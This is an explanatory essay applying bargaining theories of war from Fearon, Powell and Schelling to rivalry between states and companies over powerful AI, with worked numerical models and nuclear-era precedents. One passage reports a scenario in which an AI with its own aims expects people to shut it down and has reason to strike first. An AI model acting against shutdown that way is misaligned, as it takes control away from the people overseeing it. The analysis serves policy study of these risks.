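# How mutual threats between rivals with powerful AI can end in catastrophe

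## Why do rivals ever fight, if a deal would leave both better off?

Several American companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and some developers in other countries want to do the same. A government that sees a rival getting close to such a system may fear for its own independence. It can threaten, sabotage or attack the rival, or rush its own system into use before anyone has made it safe. Any of these could end in catastrophe, including for the side that acted. Since long before AI, game theorists and the international relations scholars who treat war as a failure of bargaining have studied how rivals reach such outcomes when both would have preferred peace.

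War is puzzling because it destroys things. The two sides could have agreed beforehand on whatever settlement the war finally produces, and kept the lives, cities and money lost in the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked whether two governments that weigh these losses properly could still end up fighting. He therefore set aside two familiar explanations, that leaders are irrational and that they leave soldiers and citizens to bear the losses, though he thought both important in practice. Pointing out that no world government stops them does not help much, because it does not explain why anybody would choose the more destructive option.

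### Games, threats and promises

In this literature, a game is any situation in which the best choice for each participant, or player, depends on what the others do. Each player assigns every possible outcome a number, called a payoff, that is higher for outcomes it likes better. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the mathematician John Nash proposed equilibrium in 1951 as a general way of solving games.

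Suppose two drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Crossing first is worth 1 to a driver, waiting is worth 0, and a collision is worth -10 to each. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. There are therefore two equilibria, in which one driver crosses and the other waits, and each driver prefers the one in which they cross first.

Rivals also share an interest in not colliding. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argued that most interesting international conflicts mix opposed and shared interests. Pure opposition, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, would arise only in a war of extermination. Schelling later recalled that even John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told him he had not grasped that conflict and common interest could be part of the same situation until he read the book.

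When rivals' interests partly conflict and partly overlap, each side can try to influence the other with threats and promises. A side makes a threat by saying it will cause harm if the other behaves in a certain way, and a promise by saying it will then provide a benefit or refrain from harm. Either can be used for deterrence, which aims to stop the other side from acting, or for compellence, which aims to make it act (Slantchev 2014, *National Security Strategy*).

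Many threats would hurt the party that carried them out. A country that vows to fight if invaded would do so anyway, but one that vows all-out war over a small border incursion would have no reason to follow through once the incursion had happened. A threat or promise works only if it is credible, meaning that the other side believes the speaker will carry it out because doing so will be in the speaker's interest when the time comes.

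A party can pass the test by changing its own situation. Schelling imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying he will not go higher convinces nobody. But he could make an enforceable bet with a third person that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, and he can prove this by showing the seller the contract. The seller's best reply is to find the third person and pay that person to cancel the bet. Governments do something similar when they stake their reputation on a public pledge or station troops where the troops could not escape an attack. Slantchev groups the methods into limiting one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Manipulating risk includes brinkmanship, which means pressuring a rival by raising the chance of a disaster that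 neither side fully controls.

A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the side making it more than the target. The driver of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and the other driver will give way if he believes the threat. But a threat must come with a promise not to punish a rival that complies, because a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. Schelling concluded from this that a side with too great a capacity for surprise nuclear attack may provoke the attack it hoped to deter, because the other side would rather strike first than lose its weapons.

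Analysts rank hostile acts by severity on an escalation ladder, which runs from spying to open war. Near the top are preemptive and preventive attacks. In a preemptive attack, one side strikes because it believes its rival is about to. In a preventive attack, one side strikes because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even though the rival may have no plan to attack. Preemption is tempting when there is a large first-strike advantage, meaning that striking first is much better than being struck first. A secure second strike, meaning forces that can inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation even after a surprise attack, removes most of that temptation.

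### The bargaining range

Fearon's model has two sides, A and B, and something that both of them want, such as territory. Let x be A's share of it, from 0 to 1, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. A's expected payoff from war is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA,

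and B's is 1 − p − cB. A prefers peace whenever its share x is above p − cA. B prefers peace whenever its own share, 1 − x, is above 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is below p + cB. Every split between p − cA and p + cB beats war for both sides, and these splits make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war. Since fighting always costs something, the range is never empty.

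Take p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15. A can expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.25. These add up to 0.75 because fighting would destroy the other 0.25. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both sides better off than war. At x = 0.6, for instance, A gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.25, so even A, the likely winner of a war, does better to settle.

The costs in this model are relative to the stakes. If the prize doubled in value while the destruction stayed the same, cA and cB would fall by half, and the range would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.675. A larger prize therefore narrows the range for compromise but never eliminates it.

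The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considered particularly demanding. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither leader can prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a guaranteed half (Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception). And the prize must divide finely enough for some feasible split to fall inside the range both sides prefer to war. If all three hold, some agreement would have satisfied both sides, contrary to the common picture of war as deadlock. The question is then why they did not reach it.

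### How bargains fail

Fearon's first answer is private information, meaning things one side knows about its own strength or intentions that the other does not. In a lawsuit, for example, both parties would save legal fees by settling, but each knows things about its own case that the other does not, and has a motive to make that case sound stronger than it is. As a result, some suits go to trial even though both parties would have been better off settling.

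The model shows why a sensible party might accept the risk of war. Suppose A must make one final demand without knowing whether B's cost of fighting is 0.05 or 0.25, which are equally likely. If A demands 0.65, B gives in whichever cost it has, and A gets 0.65 for certain. If A demands 0.85, B gives in if its cost is high and fights if its cost is low. A's payoff from war is 0.5, so its expected payoff from demanding 0.85 is half of 0.85 plus half of 0.5, or 0.675. This is slightly more than 0.65, so A demands 0.85, knowing that there is an even chance of war.

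B cannot avert this by announcing that war would do it little harm, because it would announce the same if war would do it great harm. Fearon proves that, under fairly general conditions, such statements do not change the risk of war if B loses nothing by making them. A costly signal might persuade A. This is an action that reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. Mobilising troops is a standard example, but it can also make war more likely.

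Disagreement about who would win can also prevent a deal. If A puts its own chance of victory at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will take no less than 0.5 and B no less than 0.55. Those shares add up to 1.05, more than the whole. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if the attack began at once. Japan had better intelligence and a sound plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have spoiled it.

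Fearon doubted that secrets about military strength often cause war. If they did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude that a stubborn opponent is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suspected that ordinary limits on reasoning about a complicated world might explain more of the disagreements over strength than secrets do.

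Bargaining can also fail when nobody hides anything. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose one stranger wants to sell a bicycle to another by post. The buyer won't pay first, because the seller could keep the money without shipping the bicycle, and the seller won't ship first, because the buyer could keep the bicycle without paying. They need someone to hold the money until the bicycle arrives, but states have no higher authority to enforce their deals in this way.

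For states, Fearon traces the problem to three sources. The first is a large first-strike advantage, which tempts each side to break any peace by surprise. The second is a coming shift in power, because the rising side cannot commit to limiting its demands once it is strong. Powell (2006) later made this case central to his own account of war. The third arises when the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, in large part because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks this mistrust may have helped cause a war that both countries clearly wanted to avoid.

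Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes can't be divided. If two sisters inherit a piano, for example, half of it is no use to either. When A must get everything or nothing, x can only be 1 or 0. Both values fall outside the range of 0.5 to 0.75, so one side would always rather fight. But one sister can keep the piano and pay the other, or they can toss a coin. Fearon thought states could usually do something similar, and he found this the least convincing of his three explanations. European princes once bought and sold land, and Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

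A lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance of the whole prize would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both would prefer it to war. But after the draw, the loser would have nothing. It could still expect 0.5 from fighting if it is A, or 0.25 if it is B, so it would have reason to reject the result. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are commitment problems and offer no separate explanation of war.

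Secrets and unenforceable promises are always present in world politics, yet most disputes end without fighting. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, therefore calls Fearon's conditions necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon had anticipated part of this criticism. His mechanisms explain how sensible governments could fight at all, but explaining a particular war also requires finding what made a mechanism lead to war in that case, such as the size of a power shift or the costs of war relative to the stakes.

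### What powerful AI changes

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is the far end of that range. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Most of the argument rests on the fear that one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to secure its preferred outcome against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely.

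Nobody knows whether AI could give a country a decisive advantage. To have one against a nuclear-armed rival, the country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, and Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that this is possible. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney puts the chance above 50 per cent for a country that reaches superintelligence alone. A reader who had looked into the same question commented under the essay that the chance was below 10 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements. But governments act on what they believe, and Patell and Guest expect fear of such an advantage to grow as AI progresses, even if the technical question stays open.

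The prospect of such an advantage would make bargaining harder in all three of Fearon's ways. Each side would have more private information, because satellites can help to estimate a data centre's capacity but, as Delaney points out, cannot easily show what algorithms run inside it. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI ability are imprecise, so two sides could go to war with each expecting to win. Commitments would be weaker, because by definition nobody could punish a country with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking its earlier agreements. The prize would also be hard to divide, since two rivals cannot both stand above all others. They could in principle share the wealth the technology produced, and Delaney thinks a guaranteed share would look very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war, but nobody can give that guarantee. The bargaining range also narrows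 when a government believes its survival is at stake, because the costs of war then look small compared with the prize.

Even if fewer deals would leave both sides better off than war, there are reasons to expect governments to choose one over fighting. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They accept that either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at runaway speed.

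The players need not be states. Two companies in one country have a government above them that will enforce their contracts and arrest anyone who burns down a competitor's data centre. Without such a government, even small players start to behave like nations. Schelling observed that criminal gangs, which cannot take a broken agreement to court, fight limited wars, form alliances and worry about losing face. A company with no state behind it would be at a disadvantage against a foreign government, because it has no army or nuclear deterrent and could not sign a treaty. But foreign governments may not believe that the company lacks state backing. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

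An AI system that pursued aims of its own would find it even harder to make a binding deal. People trust a company's promises partly because they can sue if it breaks them. An AI cannot sign a contract in its own name or sue over a broken one, so neither it nor the people dealing with it could rely on the law to enforce a deal. In a scenario Rendall and colleagues describe, people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects that they may try to shut it down, and each side then has a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

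## When does a rival's coming advantage make it rational to attack now?

Two countries may go to war even if neither has any secrets and they agree on exactly how strong each is today and will be next year. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that this can happen when one of them is about to lose a lot of power quickly, because the rising side cannot commit to a deal that would satisfy the declining side.

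### Powell's argument in numbers

Two periods are enough to show how this works. In each period there is a prize worth 1. The declining side would win a war today with probability p1, and a war tomorrow with a lower probability p2. Whoever wins a war today keeps the prize in both periods. Fighting costs the declining side a one-off amount c, so if it attacks today it can expect

2 × p1 − c.

If it waits, the most the rising side can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising side will give it only as much as it could get by fighting, which is p2 − c, or nothing if a war would cost it more than it could expect to win. Waiting is therefore worth at most

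1 + max(0, p2 − c),

where max means the larger of the two numbers. The declining side does better to attack when the first amount exceeds the second. This happens exactly when 2 × p1 − 1 is larger than both p2 and c. If p1 is 0.7, both must be below 0.4.

| Chance of winning later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Extra loss if dominated | Payoff from attacking | Best payoff from waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
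| 0.1 | 0.1 | none | 1.3 | 1.0 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | none | 1.3 | 1.4 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | none | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.7 | Attack |

In the first case, both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining side all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's. The declining side would get 1.4 instead of the 1.3 it expects from war. The rising side would get 0.6, the same as it could expect to win by fighting, without suffering the damage of a war. But by tomorrow the declining side would have nothing to gain from fighting, so the rising side would have no reason to hand over the 0.4. The declining side foresees this, so it attacks today.

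If p2 is 0.5 instead, the declining side can still expect 0.4 from a war tomorrow, so the rising side will have to give it at least that much to keep the peace. A more destructive war also makes waiting the better choice, as the third row shows.

The first three rows assume that the worst outcome for the loser is to go without the prize. In the last row, the declining side loses a further 0.3 if it ends up dominated, perhaps because it loses its independence. If it waits, this loss is certain, and its payoff falls from 1 to 0.7. If it attacks, it has only a 0.3 chance of losing the war, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and its payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.81.

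The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Consider a version with three periods, where c is still 0.1 and the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.65 to 0.1. If it falls all at once after the first period, attacking immediately is worth 3 × 0.65 − 0.1 = 1.85, while waiting is worth at most 1.1. If it instead falls to 0.5 in the second period and 0.1 in the third, the declining side could expect 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 from a war in the second period. The rising side can offer that much from the second period's prize, so waiting is worth up to 1.9 and the peace holds.

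In the two-period version only a side with a better than even chance of winning ever attacks, because today's prize is half of everything at stake. Powell's own model has no last period, so even a likely loser may attack. War destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the declining side's chance of winning drops by Δ after the first round. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks whenever

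Δ × (1 − d) > d.

For example, it would start a war that destroyed a fifth of the prize to prevent a fall of more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy half the prize or more, no fall is large enough to justify attacking, since Δ cannot exceed 1. A nuclear war might well be that destructive. But if being dominated brings a further loss, attacking could still be rational, as in the last row of the table.

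Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves a source of power, building on a 1996 result of Fearon's. If each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the weaker side gives way step by step and the two never fight. But they can fight, even though each knows everything about the other, if a single concession changes the odds abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Advanced chips could fit either case, because a few more may give a rival slightly better AI or just enough to build a system that can improve itself without human help.

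A government may also attack because it expects removing a rival's threat to cost less than deterring that rival year after year. Powell points out that most models of war leave out the cost of the forces needed for deterrence. An endless race to keep up with a rival's AI could raise that cost until war is the cheaper choice.

Learning more about a rival does not always prevent war. British leaders in 1938 were unsure how much territory Hitler wanted. In Powell's account, they went to war the next year because they had become more confident that they could not accept his demands. More openness about AI could likewise lead a government to go to war if it finds out that its rival is further ahead than it thought.

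### Could AI take away a nuclear deterrent?

How far AI could lower p2 depends largely on nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China keep some of theirs on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can strike back after being attacked. As long as those forces can survive a surprise attack, even a country with much better AI would have to be careful about what it demanded of the other two.

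Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which AI might change this. It might locate submarines and mobile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them, or make it possible to build a missile defence that stops every missile. Cyberattacks could disable the systems leaders use to command their nuclear forces, and a government might enter a crisis without knowing that an intruder was already inside those systems. These changes might also come faster than military planners are used to. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

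However, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a nuclear power's weapons at about the same time to disarm it. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and AI gives its rival a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is about 60 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one submarine survives, and one can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Missile defences might stop some of those warheads, but nobody could test the defences against a real attack beforehand.

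In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would end nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest cite them for the view that a decisive advantage would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Patell and Guest also report that Coates, in a study still forthcoming in February 2026, thought a country was unlikely to gain such an advantage by being the only one with powerful AI.

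The target can also respond. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. An attacker would also need time to buy and build whatever its AI designs, and the target could use that time to build decoys or move its launchers more often, perhaps with the help of its own AI. Other analysts think spies would soon steal the secrets behind any advantage.

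These are strong reasons to doubt that a country could disarm a nuclear rival soon after building powerful AI. They are weaker if the AI is far more intelligent than people and has had years to work on the problem. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about such an AI's abilities with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If they are right, nobody should be confident that such an AI could not disarm a nuclear rival, though the comparison gives no reason to think that it could.

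### Why a perceived advantage is enough

Governments act on what they believe, so one that wrongly expects its rival to become unbeatable has the same reason to attack as one that expects this correctly. Rendall and colleagues add that even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

But the government would have to be fairly sure that its rival's AI will be decisive. In the first row of the table, suppose the declining side believes there is a probability q that the AI will cut the declining side's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.1, and that otherwise the chance will stay at 0.7. Attacking is still worth 1.3. Waiting is worth 1 if the AI proves decisive and 1.6 if it does not, or 1.6 − 0.6q on average. Attacking is therefore rational only if q is above 0.5. With the more destructive war and the extra loss in the last row, q has to be above 0.78.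 If being dominated were as bad as losing a whole period's prize, the threshold would fall back to 0.5.

Delaney and the reader who disagreed with him gave estimates on opposite sides of 0.5, so two governments that held their views could make opposite choices even if they agreed on everything else in the first row. The reader doubted that AI could become much better than the best human hackers and thought that countries would find defences against swarms of drones. Another reader expected foreign governments to see superintelligence mostly as a harmless commercial product, whose military uses would spread gradually, as those of computers did.

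Patell and Guest point out that a rival of the United States would have to believe three things to feel certain of its own ruin: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that Americans would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A government that was 80 per cent sure of each, given the ones before, would be only 51 per cent sure of all three. They conclude that American promises of restraint might prevent an attack even if they were not fully convincing.

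*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's approach, based on large language models, will lead to superintelligence. That doubt may make a Chinese attack less likely for now. But IAPS also expects China to follow American progress closely, because American companies probably cannot keep its spies out. If the approach did work, Chinese leaders might change their minds suddenly, after years of not preparing for superintelligence.

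RAND has run exercises that give some evidence of how officials and experts might react. Participants advise a simulated American government during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Participants do not bear the consequences of a war, so the exercises are better evidence that such beliefs push people toward aggression than of what a president would do.

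### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. By this measure, the American lead has lasted for years, but Chinese models have improved at roughly the same rate. The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out systems that companies use only internally, which may be further ahead.

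Seven months would matter little if AI changed armies and economies as slowly as most technologies have. But if AI were speeding up its own development, a small lead might grow into a much larger one, as Patell and Guest note. Rendall and colleagues think this acceleration has arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering at AI companies. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

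If a rival can steal the American advantage in AI, it might prefer that to going to war over it. Miles Brundage, writing in the Perry World House collection, says that leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their systems. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, held back mainly by how much computing power they have to adapt and run what they take.

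AI could also shift power towards either the United States or China. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, sets out how each might gain or lose power and influence as AI develops. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. If Chinese leaders expect AI to strengthen China, they have less reason to fight, but American leaders who expect the same shift might be tempted to attack.

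### The case that preventive war is unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive attack in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and a later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. In their framework, four variables determine the risk, and each has a counterpart in Powell's model.

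One is the expected shift in power. *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), quotes their finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the changes will be rapid and the first mover's lead will last. In the model, this means a low p2 that arrives quickly. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that has fallen behind may think it has time to catch up.

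In this framework, the choice also depends on whether an attack would work. The table assumes that a country that wins a war today is sure of the prize tomorrow. If victory instead gave it only a 50% chance of tomorrow's prize, because the rival might rebuild, attacking in the first row would be worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.1, or 0.95, which is less than the 1 from waiting. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that an attack on AI could do even this much. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to launch one.

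Governments can make an attack less likely to work. Burdette and Demelash suggest that if AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, governments should spread them out, harden them and build spares. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

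Leaders must also weigh the dangers of attacking, and for nuclear powers the main one is escalation. According to Burdette and Demelash, leaders might gamble on an attack if they thought they could stop the rival without starting a general war. If they expected a general war, attacking could bring about the ruin they were trying to prevent.

Finally, leaders must judge whether conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash define conflict to include both armed conflict and the excessive demands a rival might make once it was stronger. Powell's model assumes that the rising side always takes all it can. But if the declining side in the first row saw more than a 60 per cent chance that its rival would let it keep half of tomorrow's prize, waiting would be better than attacking. It therefore matters a great deal whether a government can convince others that it will not exploit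 its power.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a country was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it. The model provides a possible explanation. A country that already had AGI might expect to win a war with little damage to itself, with p1 at 0.9 and c at 0.1. If its chance of winning would fall to 0.5 once the rival caught up, attacking would be worth 1.7 and waiting at most 1.4. A country without AGI might have only an even chance of winning and face nuclear retaliation, with c at 0.5. Even if p2 fell to 0.1, attacking would be worth 0.5 and waiting 1. With these numbers, the leading country is more dangerous, although most of the debate is about what a desperate laggard might do.

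Clark concludes from the RAND work that telling governments AI will transform the balance of power could make war more likely, because leaders who believe this are more likely to attack. He notes that most people would still find it crazy not to tell them. If AI does turn out to be that powerful, leaders will presumably notice anyway, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

### The case that the risk is high

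Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at one extreme of expert opinion and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the other. The latter three argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect threats of sabotage before open war, and hope that such threats could keep the peace. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, argues that building superintelligence in itself gives states a reason for conflict.

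Brundage explains why the restraint of the Cold War may be a poor guide. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a fairly stable relationship only after years of diplomacy, contact between their armed forces and work on ideas such as mutually assured destruction. AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, or leaders could think it was about to. Because the same systems have civilian and military uses, each side may also assume the worst about what the other is doing. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might then feel it had to strike on incomplete information. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between the United States and China and also finds that instability grows when the players might obtain "wonder weapons" or strike preemptively.

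Both camps agree that a large, sudden and lasting shift in power would make war more likely. They disagree about whether leaders will see such a shift coming, and whether an attack could stop it without intolerable consequences. The sceptics have the stronger case on the second question at present, because nobody has described a conventional attack that would reliably end an American or Chinese AI programme. Opinion on the first question could change quickly. Leaders who did see such a shift coming might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as Rendall and colleagues point out American leaders did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

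### What governments did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the nearest precedent, because the bomb, like powerful AI, was expected to give its owner a large and rapid gain in power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, and its main rival, the Soviet Union, was hostile and certain to build them eventually. Some senior Americans wanted to use the advantage while they had it. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for a war to compel peace. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war within days, and Eisenhower's government formally rejected it in 1954.

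In terms of the model, American planners thought p1 was too low and c too high. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, judged that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. It also objected that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, a consideration the model leaves out. The timing would also have been hard to get right, because a government that plans to attack just before the balance shifts may find that it is already too late. Days before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it.

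American officials again considered attacking when China was building its bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help stop the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following year a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify an attack with high political and military risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a weapon than attack without provocation, and China tested one in October. This case resembles the second row of the table, in which the declining side keeps enough power to make waiting worthwhile.

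Israel made the opposite choice about Iraq. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built near Baghdad and that Israeli leaders feared would produce material for bombs. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate, and Israel had only one building to destroy. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a larger, secret weapons programme, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991.

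Iran also lacked nuclear weapons when Israel attacked it in June 2025. The United States joined nine days later, bombing enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Both countries attacked Iran again in 2026, so the 2025 attacks did not settle the dispute the way a victory does in Powell's model. An attacker that has to attack repeatedly should count its losses from every round, which makes the first attack less attractive than it looks on its own.

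In these cases governments attacked when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons or call on an ally to do so, and held back when they expected a major war. The United States and China are both nuclear powers with AI industries spread over many sites, so an attack by either on the other would be more like the attacks that Truman and Johnson decided against. That supports Burdette and Demelash's conclusion. But five cases are a small sample, and in the two where the United States held back, it expected to be less safe once its rival had the bomb but still able to retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. A government that expected a rival's AI to take away its nuclear deterrent would face the extra loss in the last row of the table, and no nuclear programme has ever threatened a nuclear power with that loss.

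## How can two sides that both want peace end up striking first?

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad if the burglar left. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and either may fire to avoid being shot. Schelling (1958) used this example in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for RAND, to ask whether each side's fear could increase the other's until two sensible governments attacked each other, even though both preferred peace. Neither government needs to expect a shift in power, unlike the declining side in Powell's model.

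### The choice between waiting and striking

Suppose each side must decide whether to wait or strike without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the deciding side's losses for each combination of choices.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | b |
| Strike | a | m |

Peace costs nothing. Striking a rival that was waiting costs a, which includes any retaliation and the loss of a peace that would have lasted. A simultaneous war costs m, which is more than a, and being struck first costs b, which is more still. If a side thinks there is a probability q that the other will strike, waiting costs it q × b on average, and striking costs it q × m + (1 − q) × a. Striking is the cheaper choice when

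q > a / (a + b − m).

Here a is the cost of striking by mistake, and b − m is the extra cost of waiting by mistake.

If both countries keep their missiles in the open, the first to strike can destroy most of the other's. Suppose a is 10, m is 60 and b is 100. The threshold is then 10/50, or 20 per cent, so a country that sees a one-in-four chance of being attacked does better to strike. If both countries have a secure second strike, a, m and b might be 90, 95 and 100. The threshold rises to 90/95, or about 95 per cent, because war is terrible however it starts and striking first reduces the damage very little.

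In each case, it is an equilibrium for both sides to wait, and also for both to strike. Because a is greater than zero, neither side would attack if it were sure its rival would wait.

Schelling found that when both sides know the risks, a slight increase in the chance of attack can make war certain, but a small risk doesn't grow steadily just because each side worries about the other's worries. Suppose each side has a 15 per cent chance of attacking by accident or out of madness, and both know this. With the exposed missiles, waiting is still better for both, so the chance stays at 15 per cent. But if one side's chance of attacking by accident rises to 21 per cent, its rival will strike in self-defence. The first side foresees this, so it strikes too.

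A country's ability to launch a surprise attack can provoke its rival to strike first, so Schelling even suggests that the country should pay to improve the rival's warning system, if it can. He compares the two countries to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone else

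In practice, governments do not know each other's thresholds. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a government's rival would strike whatever happened. Otherwise, the rival's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. Both governments know these odds.

Every government faces at least a 5 per cent chance of attack, so any government whose threshold for striking first is below 5 per cent will strike. That brings the share striking to 11 per cent, which leads governments with thresholds between 5 and 11 per cent to strike too. The share then climbs to 18, 26 and 36 per cent, and after five more rounds it includes every government, although 95 per cent of them would have preferred peace. The governments go through all these rounds in their reasoning, before any of them attacks.

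If the thresholds are spread between 0.2 and 0.8 instead, a 5 per cent chance of attack is too low to make anyone else strike, so the share of rivals who strike stays at 5 per cent. Aggressors alone would start the spiral only if they made up more than 20 per cent of possible rivals. Peace would still depend on confidence, because if governments somehow came to expect half of all rivals to strike, the share would climb until everyone struck.

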